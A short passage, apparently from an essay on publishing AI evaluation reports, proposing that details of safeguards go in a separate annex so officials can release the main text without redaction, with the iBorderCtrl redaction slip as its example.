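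Officials also make mistakes, as Breyer showed when he removed the black bars from the iBorderCtrl plan. Evaluators could make such mistakes less likely by putting everything about defences in a separate annex, so that an official could release the main text without redacting it. This would be easy for a test of chemistry knowledge, because the report would contain little about defences. For a test of the developer's own safeguards, the annex might be most of the document. The public would then learn more from a few pages written for it by the evaluators than from what remained after redaction.
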